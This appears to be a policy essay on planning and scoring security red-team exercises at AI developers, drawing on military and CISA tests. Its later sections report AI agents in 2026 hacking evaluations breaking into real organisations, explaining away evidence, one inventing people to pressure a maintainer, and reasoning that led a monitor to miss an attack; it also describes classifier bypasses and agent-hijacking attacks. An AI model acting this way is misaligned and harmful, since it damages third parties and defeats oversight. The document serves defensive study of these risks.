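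In December 1998, the Pentagon created its first joint cyber command, a task force to defend its networks. After several reorganisations, the task force became part of US Cyber Command. Martelle traces Cyber Command directly to Eligible Receiver. But the exercise was probably only part of the reason for creating the task force, because the intrusions of early 1998 had also shown that the old arrangements were too weak.

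BRG also reports that the red team found what looked like real foreign spies in the defence networks. Kenneth Minihan, then the NSA's director, kept this from the generals. A red team at an AI developer could find a real intruder too, and the control group would need to know immediately.

Abernethy and Michael Sare, who led the red team, later campaigned to get the records declassified. Abernethy hoped the exercise would become a case study in how vulnerable American networks were, but said "politics and agendas" had prevented it. For most of those 20 years, network defenders outside the government could learn little from the exercise except that the NSA had won.

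### Weapon systems that testers took over in a day

Pentagon testers were still breaking into weapon systems easily in the 2010s. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) examined reports of cybersecurity tests from 2012 to 2017 and concluded that most weapon systems under development had major vulnerabilities. In one test, two people got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams found passwords on the internet because nobody had changed the software's defaults when installing it.

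Once inside, testers could often do what they liked. One team watched the operators' screens in real time and could manipulate the system. Another made a message pop up telling users to insert two quarters to continue. A third downloaded 100 gigabytes of data.

Some systems did better, including one that kept out remote attackers but didn't stop insiders or people who could get physically near it, such as someone touring a ship.

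The speed of a break-in gives some idea of how little effort an attack would take. Two people working for a day is less effort than RAND allows for an OC2 attacker, a single professional with several weeks. However, a Pentagon test official made the fair point to GAO that break-in time isn't a useful measure of security. A determined attacker can spend months or years on a target, so it hardly matters whether a password lasts a few hours or a few days.

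The defenders often failed to notice the attacks. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately noisy. In one test the detection software worked correctly, but its warning light was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. When a different team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators weren't suspicious because the system often crashed. In several tests, the logs recorded what the testers did, but nobody read them.

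When operators didn't notice an attack, the Pentagon's testers told them about it and went on to test how well they responded. Some operators tried to block the testers, who easily got around them, and in one case the operators needed outside help to restore the system.

GAO's examples of unfixed flaws are harder to excuse. One programme had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same vulnerabilities to take control again. Officials said they had identified a solution but it had not been implemented, and they blamed the contractor. In another test, the team exploited ten flaws that earlier assessments had reported.

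GAO gives no overall repair rate, so these two cases don't show how common the problem was. The small contractors in the NSA's automated testing programme did much better, perhaps because the programme's software repeats the attack after each repair.

Many programme officials believed their weapons were secure, including some whose weapons had never had a cybersecurity test, and pointed to the controls they had put in place. But a control may not work as intended. One system limited what each user could do but didn't encrypt its internal communications, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it. An AI developer that lists its controls as proof of meeting SL3 offers the same kind of evidence as those officials.

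Other officials dismissed bad results as unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than a real attacker would. The test organisations and the NSA argued that real attackers have far more time and money, and that the head start makes up for some of this difference. The testers have the better argument, especially when the attacker is a state, but an AI developer's engineers will probably make the same complaint as the officials after an assumed-breach test.

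The tests probably missed many vulnerabilities. Most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. Testers generally imitated weak or moderately skilled attackers and left out special components such as industrial controls. One weapon system used its contractor's corporate network, but the testers weren't allowed to attack that network. A cloud provider could similarly refuse to let a red team at an AI developer attack its systems.

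Even simple tests can be dangerous on live systems. In some cases, scanning a weapon system made parts of it shut down, and one team had to stop for safety reasons. A developer might want to try a scan on a replica before running it on computers in use for a training run.

GAO's findings are now old. Between 2014 and GAO's report, the Pentagon issued or updated at least 15 policies to improve the security of its weapons, and the tests mostly reflect the Pentagon's practices before those changes. GAO also warned that a flaw found during development may be gone by the time a weapon enters service.

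### Five months inside a civilian agency

CISA can legally search federal civilian agencies' systems for weaknesses without their permission or advance warning. Nobody has this power over AI developers. In 2023, CISA tested a large, unnamed agency. The testers imitated foreign state hackers for about five months, then spent three months working with the agency's defenders. CISA's advisory describes both phases in unusual detail.

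The testers first got in through a web server with a known security flaw that the agency had left unfixed for three months. They promptly reported this to the few people at the agency who knew about the exercise, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the available fix and didn't investigate the affected servers thoroughly. About two weeks after the testers got in, code for exploiting the flaw became public. CISA also found that an unknown third party had exploited the flaw, though it's unclear from the advisory whether this happened at the same agency.

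From that server, the testers took over a whole section of the network. They found old backup files that any user could open, and one contained a scrambled copy of the password for a powerful account. The password was weak, so they soon worked it out. This gave them months of access to sensitive databases and web applications. But they couldn't get into the agency's Windows network, which included its office computers, because they had no passwords for it.

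The testers got into that network with a deceptive email. They sent it to employees who regularly dealt with the public, and one of them opened the malicious file. On a shared drive, the testers found a list of passwords left by a former employee. Two of the accounts had extensive privileges and passwords that nobody had changed in over eight years. The testers used these accounts to gain access to the server that controls the network's user accounts. From there, they could reach the agency's most sensitive systems, which had no noticeable extra protection.

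The testers also used the agency network's connections to a partner organisation to obtain a password there, and from that partner they found a way into a computer at a second one. CISA says ordinary assessments rarely test such routes because different organisations own the networks and legal agreements make testing difficult. All the organisations in this case were federal civilian bodies, whereas an AI developer's suppliers would each have to agree to the test.

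The agency had several chances to catch the testers.

| Sign of the attack | Why it didn't stop the testers |
|---|---|
| Security software quarantined the malicious email attachment and several other tools | Staff didn't always check the software's alerts |
| A bug in one of the testers' tools sent 8 gigabytes of traffic in an afternoon | The agency's monitoring didn't treat this as unusual |
| System administrators spent weeks looking into strange activity | They didn't tell the security team, and the testers saw them looking and moved |
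| Someone ran a suspicious file on an isolated test machine that could still reach the internet | The file contacted the testers, who learned what the agency was investigating |

The 8 gigabytes should worry AI developers in particular, because at that rate a thief could take the 62.5-gigabyte reduced model copy from the earlier example in eight afternoons. The administrators' investigation also complicates CISA's statement that the testers remained undetected, because someone at the agency had noticed something but the people responsible for responding never heard about it.

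Once the testers had achieved their main goals, they tried to attract attention by using a wider and often cruder set of methods, but this failed. Five months after the assessment began, the agency didn't appear to be actively investigating, so CISA told the agency's security team about the exercise.

In the second phase, the testers withheld the names of their tools and the computers they had used so that the defenders would find these themselves and learn to recognise an intruder's behaviour. After the defenders identified one tool, they wrote a detection rule that found several similar files but missed the testers' six other systems for controlling hacked computers. CISA says the defenders were used to catching the particular methods of their own internal red teams. This supports the Bank of England's advice to change testers between tests.

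The investigation was harder because the agency kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days. After five months, even a 90-day log would contain nothing from the first 60 days, when the testers were getting established. The testers had deliberately left the logs alone, which a real attacker might not do. They did change the dates on files, and the agency's analysts believed the false dates and got the timeline wrong. An AI developer that expects state attackers, whose intrusions often last for years, needs to keep its records of who accessed the weights for much longer than 90 days.

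The defenders also discussed their investigation through accounts on the network that the testers controlled. An intruder could have read about the plans to remove them. CISA advises organisations to use a separate communication channel during an investigation, which is easy to arrange in advance and for a control group to test.

Working together improved response times and helped the defenders begin to detect methods they had previously missed. The agency removed more than 30 per cent of its service accounts, which software uses to log in, and had changed over 85 per cent of their passwords by the time of the advisory. It also rebuilt some groups of servers from scratch because they had too many problems to repair. A second covert attack would be the best way to find out how much safer these changes have made the agency.

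CISA also tests organisations that ask for it, which is closer to what an AI developer could expect. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a test at an unnamed critical infrastructure organisation. The testers took over a dashboard for operating industrial equipment and a server that controls user accounts, according to CISA's accompanying announcement (2024). The organisation worked with CISA on the published report, and a developer could reasonably ask to do the same.

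Tests like these need skilled people for months. After reports that CISA had cut red-team staff, the agency said in March 2025 that it had ended some contracts to avoid duplicated work but hadn't laid off its red team. CISA testers who spent eight months at an AI developer would be unavailable to federal agencies during that time.

### Whether Mythos broke into classified systems

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours during a government security test. He said the information came from General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command. Warner was arguing that the government should have to test the most advanced models before their release.

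An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a narrower account on 23 June. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reports that Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies on the tests. The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

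Breaking into a system takes more than finding a flaw in a program's code, because the attacker must get past all the defences between them and the target. A model might find a flaw but be unable to use it, perhaps because another layer of security blocks the way.

Warner's words spread widely after The Economist quoted them, and some people on social media took them to mean that Mythos had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, then warned against reading them literally. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* quotes him as saying that the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions". The word "surely" suggests that he was making an inference, but it is a sensible one. Agencies keep classified networks separate from the public internet, so somebody probably had to give Mythos access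 before it could start.

There is reasonably good evidence that intelligence agencies used Mythos in authorised tests of classified systems and that it found vulnerabilities quickly. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* also cites reports that the NSA was using the model to look for weaknesses in its own systems. The claim that Mythos broke into almost all of the classified systems depends on Warner's second-hand account, and the unnamed official's version doesn't support it. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) points out that nobody has claimed an outside attacker compromised a real system.

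Neither Warner nor the official said how much access Mythos had at the start, how much people helped it, or whether defenders were trying to stop it. Without those details, we can't tell from "hours" how Mythos compares with human testers. After all, two people got into a Pentagon weapon system in one hour, years before models like Mythos existed.

There is better evidence that Mythos is good at hacking. In earlier evaluations it found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, The Next Web reports, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Britain's AI Security Institute judged it substantially more capable at cyberattacks than any model it had tested before. But more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives signed a letter asking the Trump administration to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's models, which called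 the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to Finley. The signatories had a reason to play down the danger, since they wanted the models back, but many also regularly used other models for security work.

Even the official's more modest account should matter to a developer considering an NSA red-team exercise, because the agency would probably store its findings about the developer's weaknesses on a classified system. If a model can find flaws in such systems within hours, a foreign intelligence service might find them too.

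The NSA could clear up much of the confusion without revealing any particular flaw by saying how many systems it tested, how many Mythos got into, and what access the model had at the start. CISA published more than that about its attack on the civilian agency without naming the agency.

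## Planning and scoring an exercise at an AI developer

Two published proposals describe how the US government could run red-team exercises at AI developers, and both take Eligible Receiver 97 as their model. Banerjee and Aarne propose a programme that would grow over three years, while Miyazono wants a new government office to produce results in 180 days. Both proposals give more detail about the programme than about any single exercise, so planners would still have to decide what the attackers may touch, when to stop them and how to judge the result.

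### Two proposals for a government programme

Banerjee and Aarne propose that the Department of Homeland Security, the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies set up the programme. Intelligence teams would attempt the break-ins, and specialist firms such as Gray Swan AI, Palisade Research and Trail of Bits would attempt the tampering. One or two large developers would volunteer for a pilot, and two or three more would join in the second year. By the third year, the government could make exercises compulsory for frontier developers that have large federal contracts or that it designates as critical infrastructure.

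Miyazono proposes a $250 million pilot under an AI Security Office, which the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce would create by signing an agreement. A deputy director on loan from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, would manage the red and blue teams, and another from NIST would deal with developers. The office would have about 200 staff and spend roughly 80 per cent of its money on outside contractors.

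| Day | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The two secretaries sign the agreement |
| 30 | The money arrives, the leaders take office and the office invites bids |
| 60 | The office awards 14 contracts of $10 million and three of $15 million, and data poisoning begins |
| 150 | The main exercise takes place, and contractors finish classified surveys of attacks and defences |
| 180 | Red teams demonstrate their poisoning on released models, and a committee of three officials reviews the budget |

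The 14 smaller contracts would pay two teams for each of seven tasks. Only two of the tasks are attacks, one on training data and one on developers' systems and weights. The rest are surveys, forecasts and defensive work. The attackers would therefore get four contracts worth $40 million, or 16 per cent of the budget. The three larger contracts would pay for secure computing clusters and prototype SL4 data centres.

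RAND's OC4 attacker also has ten million dollars for one operation, but it has a year, while these teams would have 90 days between signing their contracts and the main exercise. Nobody could imitate an OC5 attacker on this budget, since one OC5 operation can cost four times as much as the whole pilot.

The office would have only 30 days to choose its contractors, and a developer would presumably want them vetted before they had any access to its weights. Miyazono suggests recruiting some of the best pseudonymous jailbreakers on Twitter. They might be very good, but they would have to reveal their identities to whoever vetted them. He would also fix the date of the main exercise in advance, which would let developers prepare for it as nuclear plants did in the 1990s.

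Miyazono would judge the pilot partly by how well the poisoning worked and partly by "the value of the pre-scheduled exercise", which he doesn't define. If the red team made no progress, officials could disagree about whether the exercise was a triumph for the developer or a waste of $10 million.

Banerjee and Aarne give no budget, team size or measure of success. Their voluntary pilot is still the better way to begin, because a mistake in it would affect only one or two companies. However, the developers most willing to volunteer may have the best security, so the pilot could make the industry look safer than it is.

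Either programme would need a specification for the exercises. *AI Security Priorities* ranks writing one as the second most cost-effective project on its agenda. The specification would cover who is on the team, what resources it has, what it may attack and who makes sure the company fixes the problems it finds. No general standard exists for exercises that simulate the strongest attackers. Organisations often give their red teams too little money or put too many systems off limits, and then feel safer than they should.

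### A plan for one exercise

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a foreign intelligence service at OC4 could steal or tamper with its next model. The plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Red team | 20 people for 26 weeks, from an intelligence agency and a firm that specialises in attacking models |
| Starting access | A research engineer's account and laptop, and a description of the company's defences |
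| Extra help | Three "zero-day cards" |
| Flags for theft | A dummy weights file of realistic size, and the details of an invented training technique |
| Flags for tampering | Permission to change a marked record in a training dataset, and an altered model running on a replica of the public service |
| Control group | Six people from the developer, the agency and the cloud provider |

A red team of twenty people working for 26 weeks puts in 520 person-weeks, a tenth of the effort available to RAND's OC4 attacker. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, Nevo suggests making up the difference with privileges. The team starts with logins that a capable attacker could get and information that would otherwise take months to work out. If the team reaches a system it can't get past, it can use a card that stands for a zero-day, and the control group lets it through.

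Like the Pentagon's weapon testers, Nevo rejects the complaint that a real attacker would have failed without such help. The planners should write down the reason for each privilege before the exercise starts, to avoid arguing about this afterwards. If they can't explain why an OC4 attacker would have three zero-days that work against this company, they should hand out fewer cards.

The control group could consist of the developer's head of security, an engineer who knows the training systems, a company lawyer, two agency officials and someone from the cloud provider. Any of them could stop the exercise alone, but restarting it would take the agreement of both the developer and the agency. They would stop it if:

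- they found a real intruder;
- a live training run began to misbehave;
- the red team touched a system that wasn't on the agreed list;
- they lost contact with the red team.

Testers who reached real weights or a real customer's data would show that they had access and leave without copying anything.

This plan also connects the two halves of Banerjee and Aarne's programme. The intelligence team breaks into the live network, and the control group records every account and document the team obtains. The specialists then receive the same accounts and documents on a replica and try to change the model. If the intelligence team didn't think to look for the filter code, the specialists must work without it, as a real attacker would.

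*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) suggests scoring an exercise on how long defenders take to assess an alert, how long an intruder stays inside ("dwell time"), how fully the company adopts the fixes, and how good its disclosures are. The control group should also record which flags the team captured and how many cards it played.

These numbers need interpretation. Suppose the red team gets in on day 1, plays two cards and copies the dummy weights out on day 61. The blue team notices on day 70 and removes the intruders on day 74. The dwell time is 73 days, but a developer worried about theft should care more that the blue team noticed nine days after the weights were copied out. If the red team had poisoned a dataset on day 61 instead, the same nine-day delay might have done no harm, provided the developer hadn't yet trained on the data.

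In the same interview, Nevo argues that part of the red team's pay should depend on whether it succeeds. He has heard organisations say that their red teams always get in but that the defenders always detect them. Those detections aren't very reassuring if the testers get credit only for breaking in, since they have no reason to hide. A bonus for staying undetected would help, but it would also tempt testers to break the rules, so any team that attacks anything not on the agreed list should lose the bonus.

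At the end, the control group reports what the red team captured, what help it had and what the blue team saw at each step. The report should also list the routes nobody tried and why, so that readers don't assume those routes are safe.

### Live systems or replicas

Banerjee and Aarne want the specialist firms to attack replicas despite their doubts about realism, because tampering with a real training run could permanently corrupt the model and waste millions of dollars' worth of computing.

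A replica's main shortcoming is that it is tidier than a real network. CISA's testers got through a federal agency's defences with the help of old backup files and a list of passwords left by a former employee, which nobody building a replica would think to include. A replica also produces fewer false alarms, so a real alarm is easier to notice, and its defenders probably know it isn't the real system. A developer that tested break-ins only on a replica would mostly learn how its defences work when engineers have set them up properly.

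Replicas are much better suited to tampering. Filters and signature checks work the same way on a copy if engineers copy the settings exactly, and the red team can poison the same dataset repeatedly, resetting it each time. Testers on the live network can therefore stop, as they would at a bank, once they have shown that they could change something, and then make the change on a replica. Whatever the rules of the exercise, a small replica may still respond to poisoned data differently from the full model.

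Planners can at least check how closely the replica matches the real system, for example by sending the same 1,000 harmless samples through the real filters and the copied ones. If the two sets give different results for 40 of the samples, probably only one set has been updated, and planners should postpone the exercise.

The replica also has to be separate from all other systems. Even if it has no internet connection of its own, it may share a login system or a software server with machines that do. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated machines through a shared software server.

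### How much access the attackers should have

Banerjee and Aarne's plan to start the attackers with full access and reduce it round by round would show the least defence that still stops them. Five rounds of tampering might look like this:

| Round | What the red team starts with |
|---|---|
| 1 | An administrator's account and full knowledge of the defences |
| 2 | A training engineer's account and full knowledge of the defences |
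| 3 | A training engineer's account only |
| 4 | An office worker's account |
| 5 | Public information only |

If the red team poisons the replica's data in the first three rounds but fails in the fourth, the developer learns that its safety depends on keeping attackers out of engineers' accounts. It should spend money on protecting those accounts, or on changes that would make the attack fail in round 3 as well. It also learns that it has no good defence against a training engineer who works for a foreign government, since that person starts with everything the team had in round 3.

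If the blue team wins the first round, the organisers may not need the others, because a red team that fails with an administrator's account is unlikely to do better with an office worker's. When the defences are poor, though, starting with the most access wastes time, because the red team will win round after round before anyone learns anything useful.

Another problem is that testers remember what they saw with an account after the organisers take it back. A team that read the filter code in round 1 will do better in round 5 than a real outsider would. Bringing in new people for each round would fix this, but good testers are scarce. The blue team learns too, which pushes the results the other way.

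Bank testers, by contrast, start with little access and get a leg-up only when they are stuck. That order suits a live break-in, because the defenders can be surprised only once and the company also wants to measure how much the testers struggle early on. Starting with full access suits tampering on a replica, which engineers can reset after every round.

### What a failed attack proves

A developer that keeps a red team out will want to say that it passed. How much that is worth depends on the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding and that no attempt affects any other. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

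(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

One failed attack is therefore very weak evidence. Even if such attacks normally worked 95 per cent of the time, one in 20 would fail, and the developer might have seen one of those failures. The bound falls below 5 per cent only after 59 failures. Running 59 exercises of 26 weeks one after another would take almost 30 years, and at $10 million each they would cost $590 million, more than twice the budget of Miyazono's entire pilot.

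A 5 per cent success rate isn't very safe either. An attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 64 per cent chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64). RAND thinks the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a state that badly wanted a model could try repeatedly.

In practice the attempts aren't independent, so the true risk is higher than the table shows. Suppose half of all good red teams know a trick that always works on this developer. A team that doesn't know it could fail 59 times in a row. The formula would then give a bound of just under 5 per cent, but the next team would have an even chance of succeeding. Ten attempts by ten teams with different habits are therefore much stronger evidence than ten attempts by one team.

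The developer also changes between attempts, so old failures go out of date, as old bank tests do. Its blue team also gets used to being attacked.

The bound also applies only to attackers like those who took part. If 59 teams at OC3 all fail, the developer learns much about criminals but little about an intelligence service with zero-days that nobody else knows about. If an OC3 team succeeds, however, an OC4 attacker almost certainly could too.

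A single success is enough to show that a developer has a problem, because it rules out success rates below 5 per cent, and a developer protecting something worth billions needs the rate to be close to zero. By the same arithmetic, a single failure rules out only rates above 95 per cent. A success also gives engineers a route they can follow, repeat and close. Nevo says in the interview that there is no good way to show from first principles that a system is secure, and that the field advances mainly by finding holes and fixing them.

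### AI systems as attackers

AI agents could make large numbers of attempts practical. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts. Anthropic has since released stronger models. AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. At that rate, 59 attempts would take one person about 30 working weeks, while a developer can run many copies of a model at once.

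The same result shows why nobody should rely on one failed run. At a success rate of 30 per cent, a single attempt fails 70 per cent of the time, and five attempts all fail about 17 per cent of the time. A developer that ran the model once and saw it fail could easily conclude that a vulnerable network was safe.

Several small changes, each harmless alone, can together open an unintended security gap. AI agents also help find these gaps, because they can attack again after every change. OpenAI argues in a technical report that organisations should continuously use their own red-team agents to check that their most important protections still work, and it is now building tools to do this in its research systems.

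But 59 runs of one model are less independent than 59 attempts by different people, because every copy had the same training and probably misses the same things. Using models from several developers would help somewhat. AI agents also can't follow an employee through a door or spend three years befriending an engineer, so an exercise with only AI attackers would leave out much of what a foreign intelligence service does.

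### The test incidents of 2026

Several incidents came to light in the summer of 2026 in which AI models attacked real organisations while being tested for hacking skills. These tests were not red-team exercises against a developer, but anyone planning to use AI attackers in one would face the same difficulties.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the best-documented case, which began at OpenAI with a test that required models to exploit flaws in software on isolated machines. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck reached the internet through the shared software server and searched for answers. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran code on 41 of its production machines. Agents also took over parts of OpenAI's own research network.

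OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the server as a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the test, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity knocked the server out. OpenAI rebuilt it, the tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

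The mistake of 27 June would be easy to repeat in a red-team exercise. The responders had traced the activity to an authorised test, but they also needed to check whether the test was still within its authorisation. When the blue team calls, the control group has to check both that the activity comes from the exercise and that it is still authorised before telling anyone to stand down.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models broke into real organisations. Anthropic later found a seventh in another set of records. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did because the machines were misconfigured. Nobody had told the models which systems were in scope.

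One fictional target's name matched a real company's web address, and Claude attacked the real company. In another test, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. Anthropic initially reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic initially thought these were closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models, since the models had been misinformed. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded instead that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

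AISI's incident is the most relevant to a national security exercise because a government body ran the test. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in ten of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI stopped every run within about an hour of its first alert, but the behaviour had started three days earlier.

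More runs give a developer better statistics, but they also give the agents more chances to take unauthorised actions. At the rate AISI saw, about five of 59 runs would include such actions, and the chance that none would is less than 1 per cent. At the rate in Anthropic's first review, the chance of even one such run in 59 would be about one in 400. The rates differ so much partly because AISI had left internet access open and set a very hard task. In some of its runs, faulty instructions had also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

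### Keeping AI attackers inside the agreed limits

The firmest limits on an agent are technical. Engineers can block every network connection except those to the agreed targets, and check each path before the first run. Instructions are still worth writing carefully. When Anthropic added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead with it much less often. But in a simulation with a stated scope and no permitted solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80 per cent of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30 per cent, which is still far too often for written rules to be the only protection.

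Planners should also make sure that each flag can be reached by a permitted route and that an agent can give up. During the Hugging Face attack, 93 per cent of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on their message board were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. In the oldest of the Anthropic incidents, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after finding that it couldn't abort its task. Failure is a useful result in a red-team exercise, and a model that reports it honestly should score better than one that goes outside the agreed targets to find a flag.

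A person or an automated monitor has to watch the runs as they happen. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But one kind of monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the attack as a simulation. Monitoring network traffic as well would reduce this problem, since a connection to an outside company looks the same regardless of the agent's reasoning.

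OpenAI also expects staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. A control group could adopt the same rule, and it should rehearse the pause before the exercise, with all the agents running.

Scoring also requires isolation. The OpenAI agents passed each other stolen logins and working attacks, and one of AISI's agents left public messages that later agents found and used. When agents share information like this, 59 runs may amount to one long attempt by a large team. The exercise could still imitate a state attacker well, since a state attacker's staff also share what they find, but the developer can't count them as 59 separate runs in the formula.

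These limits make the exercise less realistic. A foreign intelligence service would be willing to go through a supplier or a public code repository, but an agent behind a strict network barrier can't. To test those routes, the developer could build a replica of the supplier's system, or use human testers who have the supplier's permission and can call the control group when they're unsure what is allowed.

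## How findings reach developers and get fixed

Suppose a red team gets into an AI developer's network through an unknown flaw in another company's remote-access software. Inside, the testers find an account that a contractor once used to evaluate models. Nobody closed it when the contract ended, and it can still read the model weights. The developer can close the account in a minute, but only the software's maker can fix the flaw, and the agency that employs the testers might prefer to keep the flaw secret.

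No agency has published rules for passing red-team findings to an AI developer. A sensible process would borrow from tests of banks and 2025 government tests of AI products.

| Step | Who should see the finding | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate warning | The control group | A wish to keep the exercise going |
| Technical report | The control group, then the engineers who will make the repair | Classification, or lawyers' worries about a written record |
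| Repair | Those engineers, and the maker of any faulty software | Secrecy about the flaw, cost, or a product deadline |
| Retest | The red team, the blue team and the control group | Testers who have moved on to other work |
| Version for other companies | Security staff at other developers | Details that identify the company, or fear of lawsuits |

The first warning should be a phone call within hours, because a real intruder could be using the same route. Closing the account the testers used right away might alert the blue team. The control group can solve this as British banks do, by making the repair and letting the testers continue as if they still had access. Repairs can still be slow after a prompt warning. The federal agency that CISA tested in 2023 took more than two weeks to install an available fix.

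The technical report comes later and lists each step, with times, accounts and tools, so that engineers can repeat the attack. It would also be very useful to a thief, so most readers should get only part of it. The engineer who manages accounts needs the name of the account used in the attack but not the details of the remote-access flaw. The company's directors may only need to know that someone could use a former contractor's login to reach the weights.

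That account stayed open because nobody was responsible for closing accounts when contracts ended, so closing it alone does not fix the cause. The repair should also include a search for similar accounts and a named person to close accounts when future contracts end. In the retest, the red team should try other forgotten accounts as well as the one it used before.

### The 2025 tests of OpenAI and Anthropic

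The nearest real case involves CAISI, the US government's AI testing office, and Britain's AI Security Institute. In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a customer's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers had early access, which helped them understand how the system worked, and later attacked the released version.

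CAISI's testers found two new flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, with help from the agent itself. At first they thought OpenAI's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker. Then they combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, it could have let an attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites they had logged into. The testers reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

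A team that knew only conventional hacking might have stopped when the flaws looked useless. This is some evidence against keeping network specialists and AI specialists entirely apart in an exercise.

OpenAI doesn't say whether CAISI repeated the attack after the repair. A basic retest would have needed only five attempts. If the repair had done nothing, an attack that works half the time would fail all five only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5^5 ≈ 0.03), assuming independent attempts, so five failures would be good evidence that the repair had helped. Showing that the success rate had dropped below 1 per cent would take 299 failures in a row.

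The British institute did repeat its attacks. From May 2025, it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get a model to answer almost any forbidden request. OpenAI gave the testers:

- unreleased versions of the safeguards;
- models with some of the usual refusals removed;
- its internal rules on biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations.

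OpenAI also switched off some defences during testing so that the institute could examine the others separately. The testers attacked, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product's software, how it enforced its policies, and how it trained its classifiers, the models that detect harmful content.

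Towards the end, the testers needed sophisticated methods to develop a universal jailbreak that got past the whole system, and their attempts set off many warnings. OpenAI argues that it would probably catch a real attacker doing this through its monitoring and eventually ban them. That is reasonable for one person with one account, but less convincing for an attacker who can open thousands, as the companies accused of distillation did.

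Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government testers similar access to the company's classifiers. The testers could see the scores as they worked, so they knew whether each change to an attack was helping. They found that a false note claiming a human had already reviewed the material could get it past the classifiers entirely, and Anthropic patched that weakness. Another attack disguised harmful conversations so well that the company restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. Anthropic kept in daily contact with the testers during critical phases.

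The companies wrote both detailed accounts, so they had some control over which failures to describe. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the work led to security improvements but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same, and adds that the testing benefited from non-public tools and information about the safeguards.

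These tests covered products and safeguards. The published accounts don't describe any attempt to break into a company's internal network, copy its weights or poison its training data. The one-day repair is a poor guide to how long such weaknesses would take to fix. OpenAI owned the faulty product, the testers could speak directly to its engineers, and the company was able to publish a description two months later. A red team from an intelligence agency might have none of those advantages.

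### Findings that most engineers may not read

Banerjee and Aarne want the government to classify the results of its exercises so that they don't become a guide for attackers. The government would share anonymised lessons with the participating companies. Only people with a security clearance could see the detailed results, which might exclude the people who have to fix the problems.

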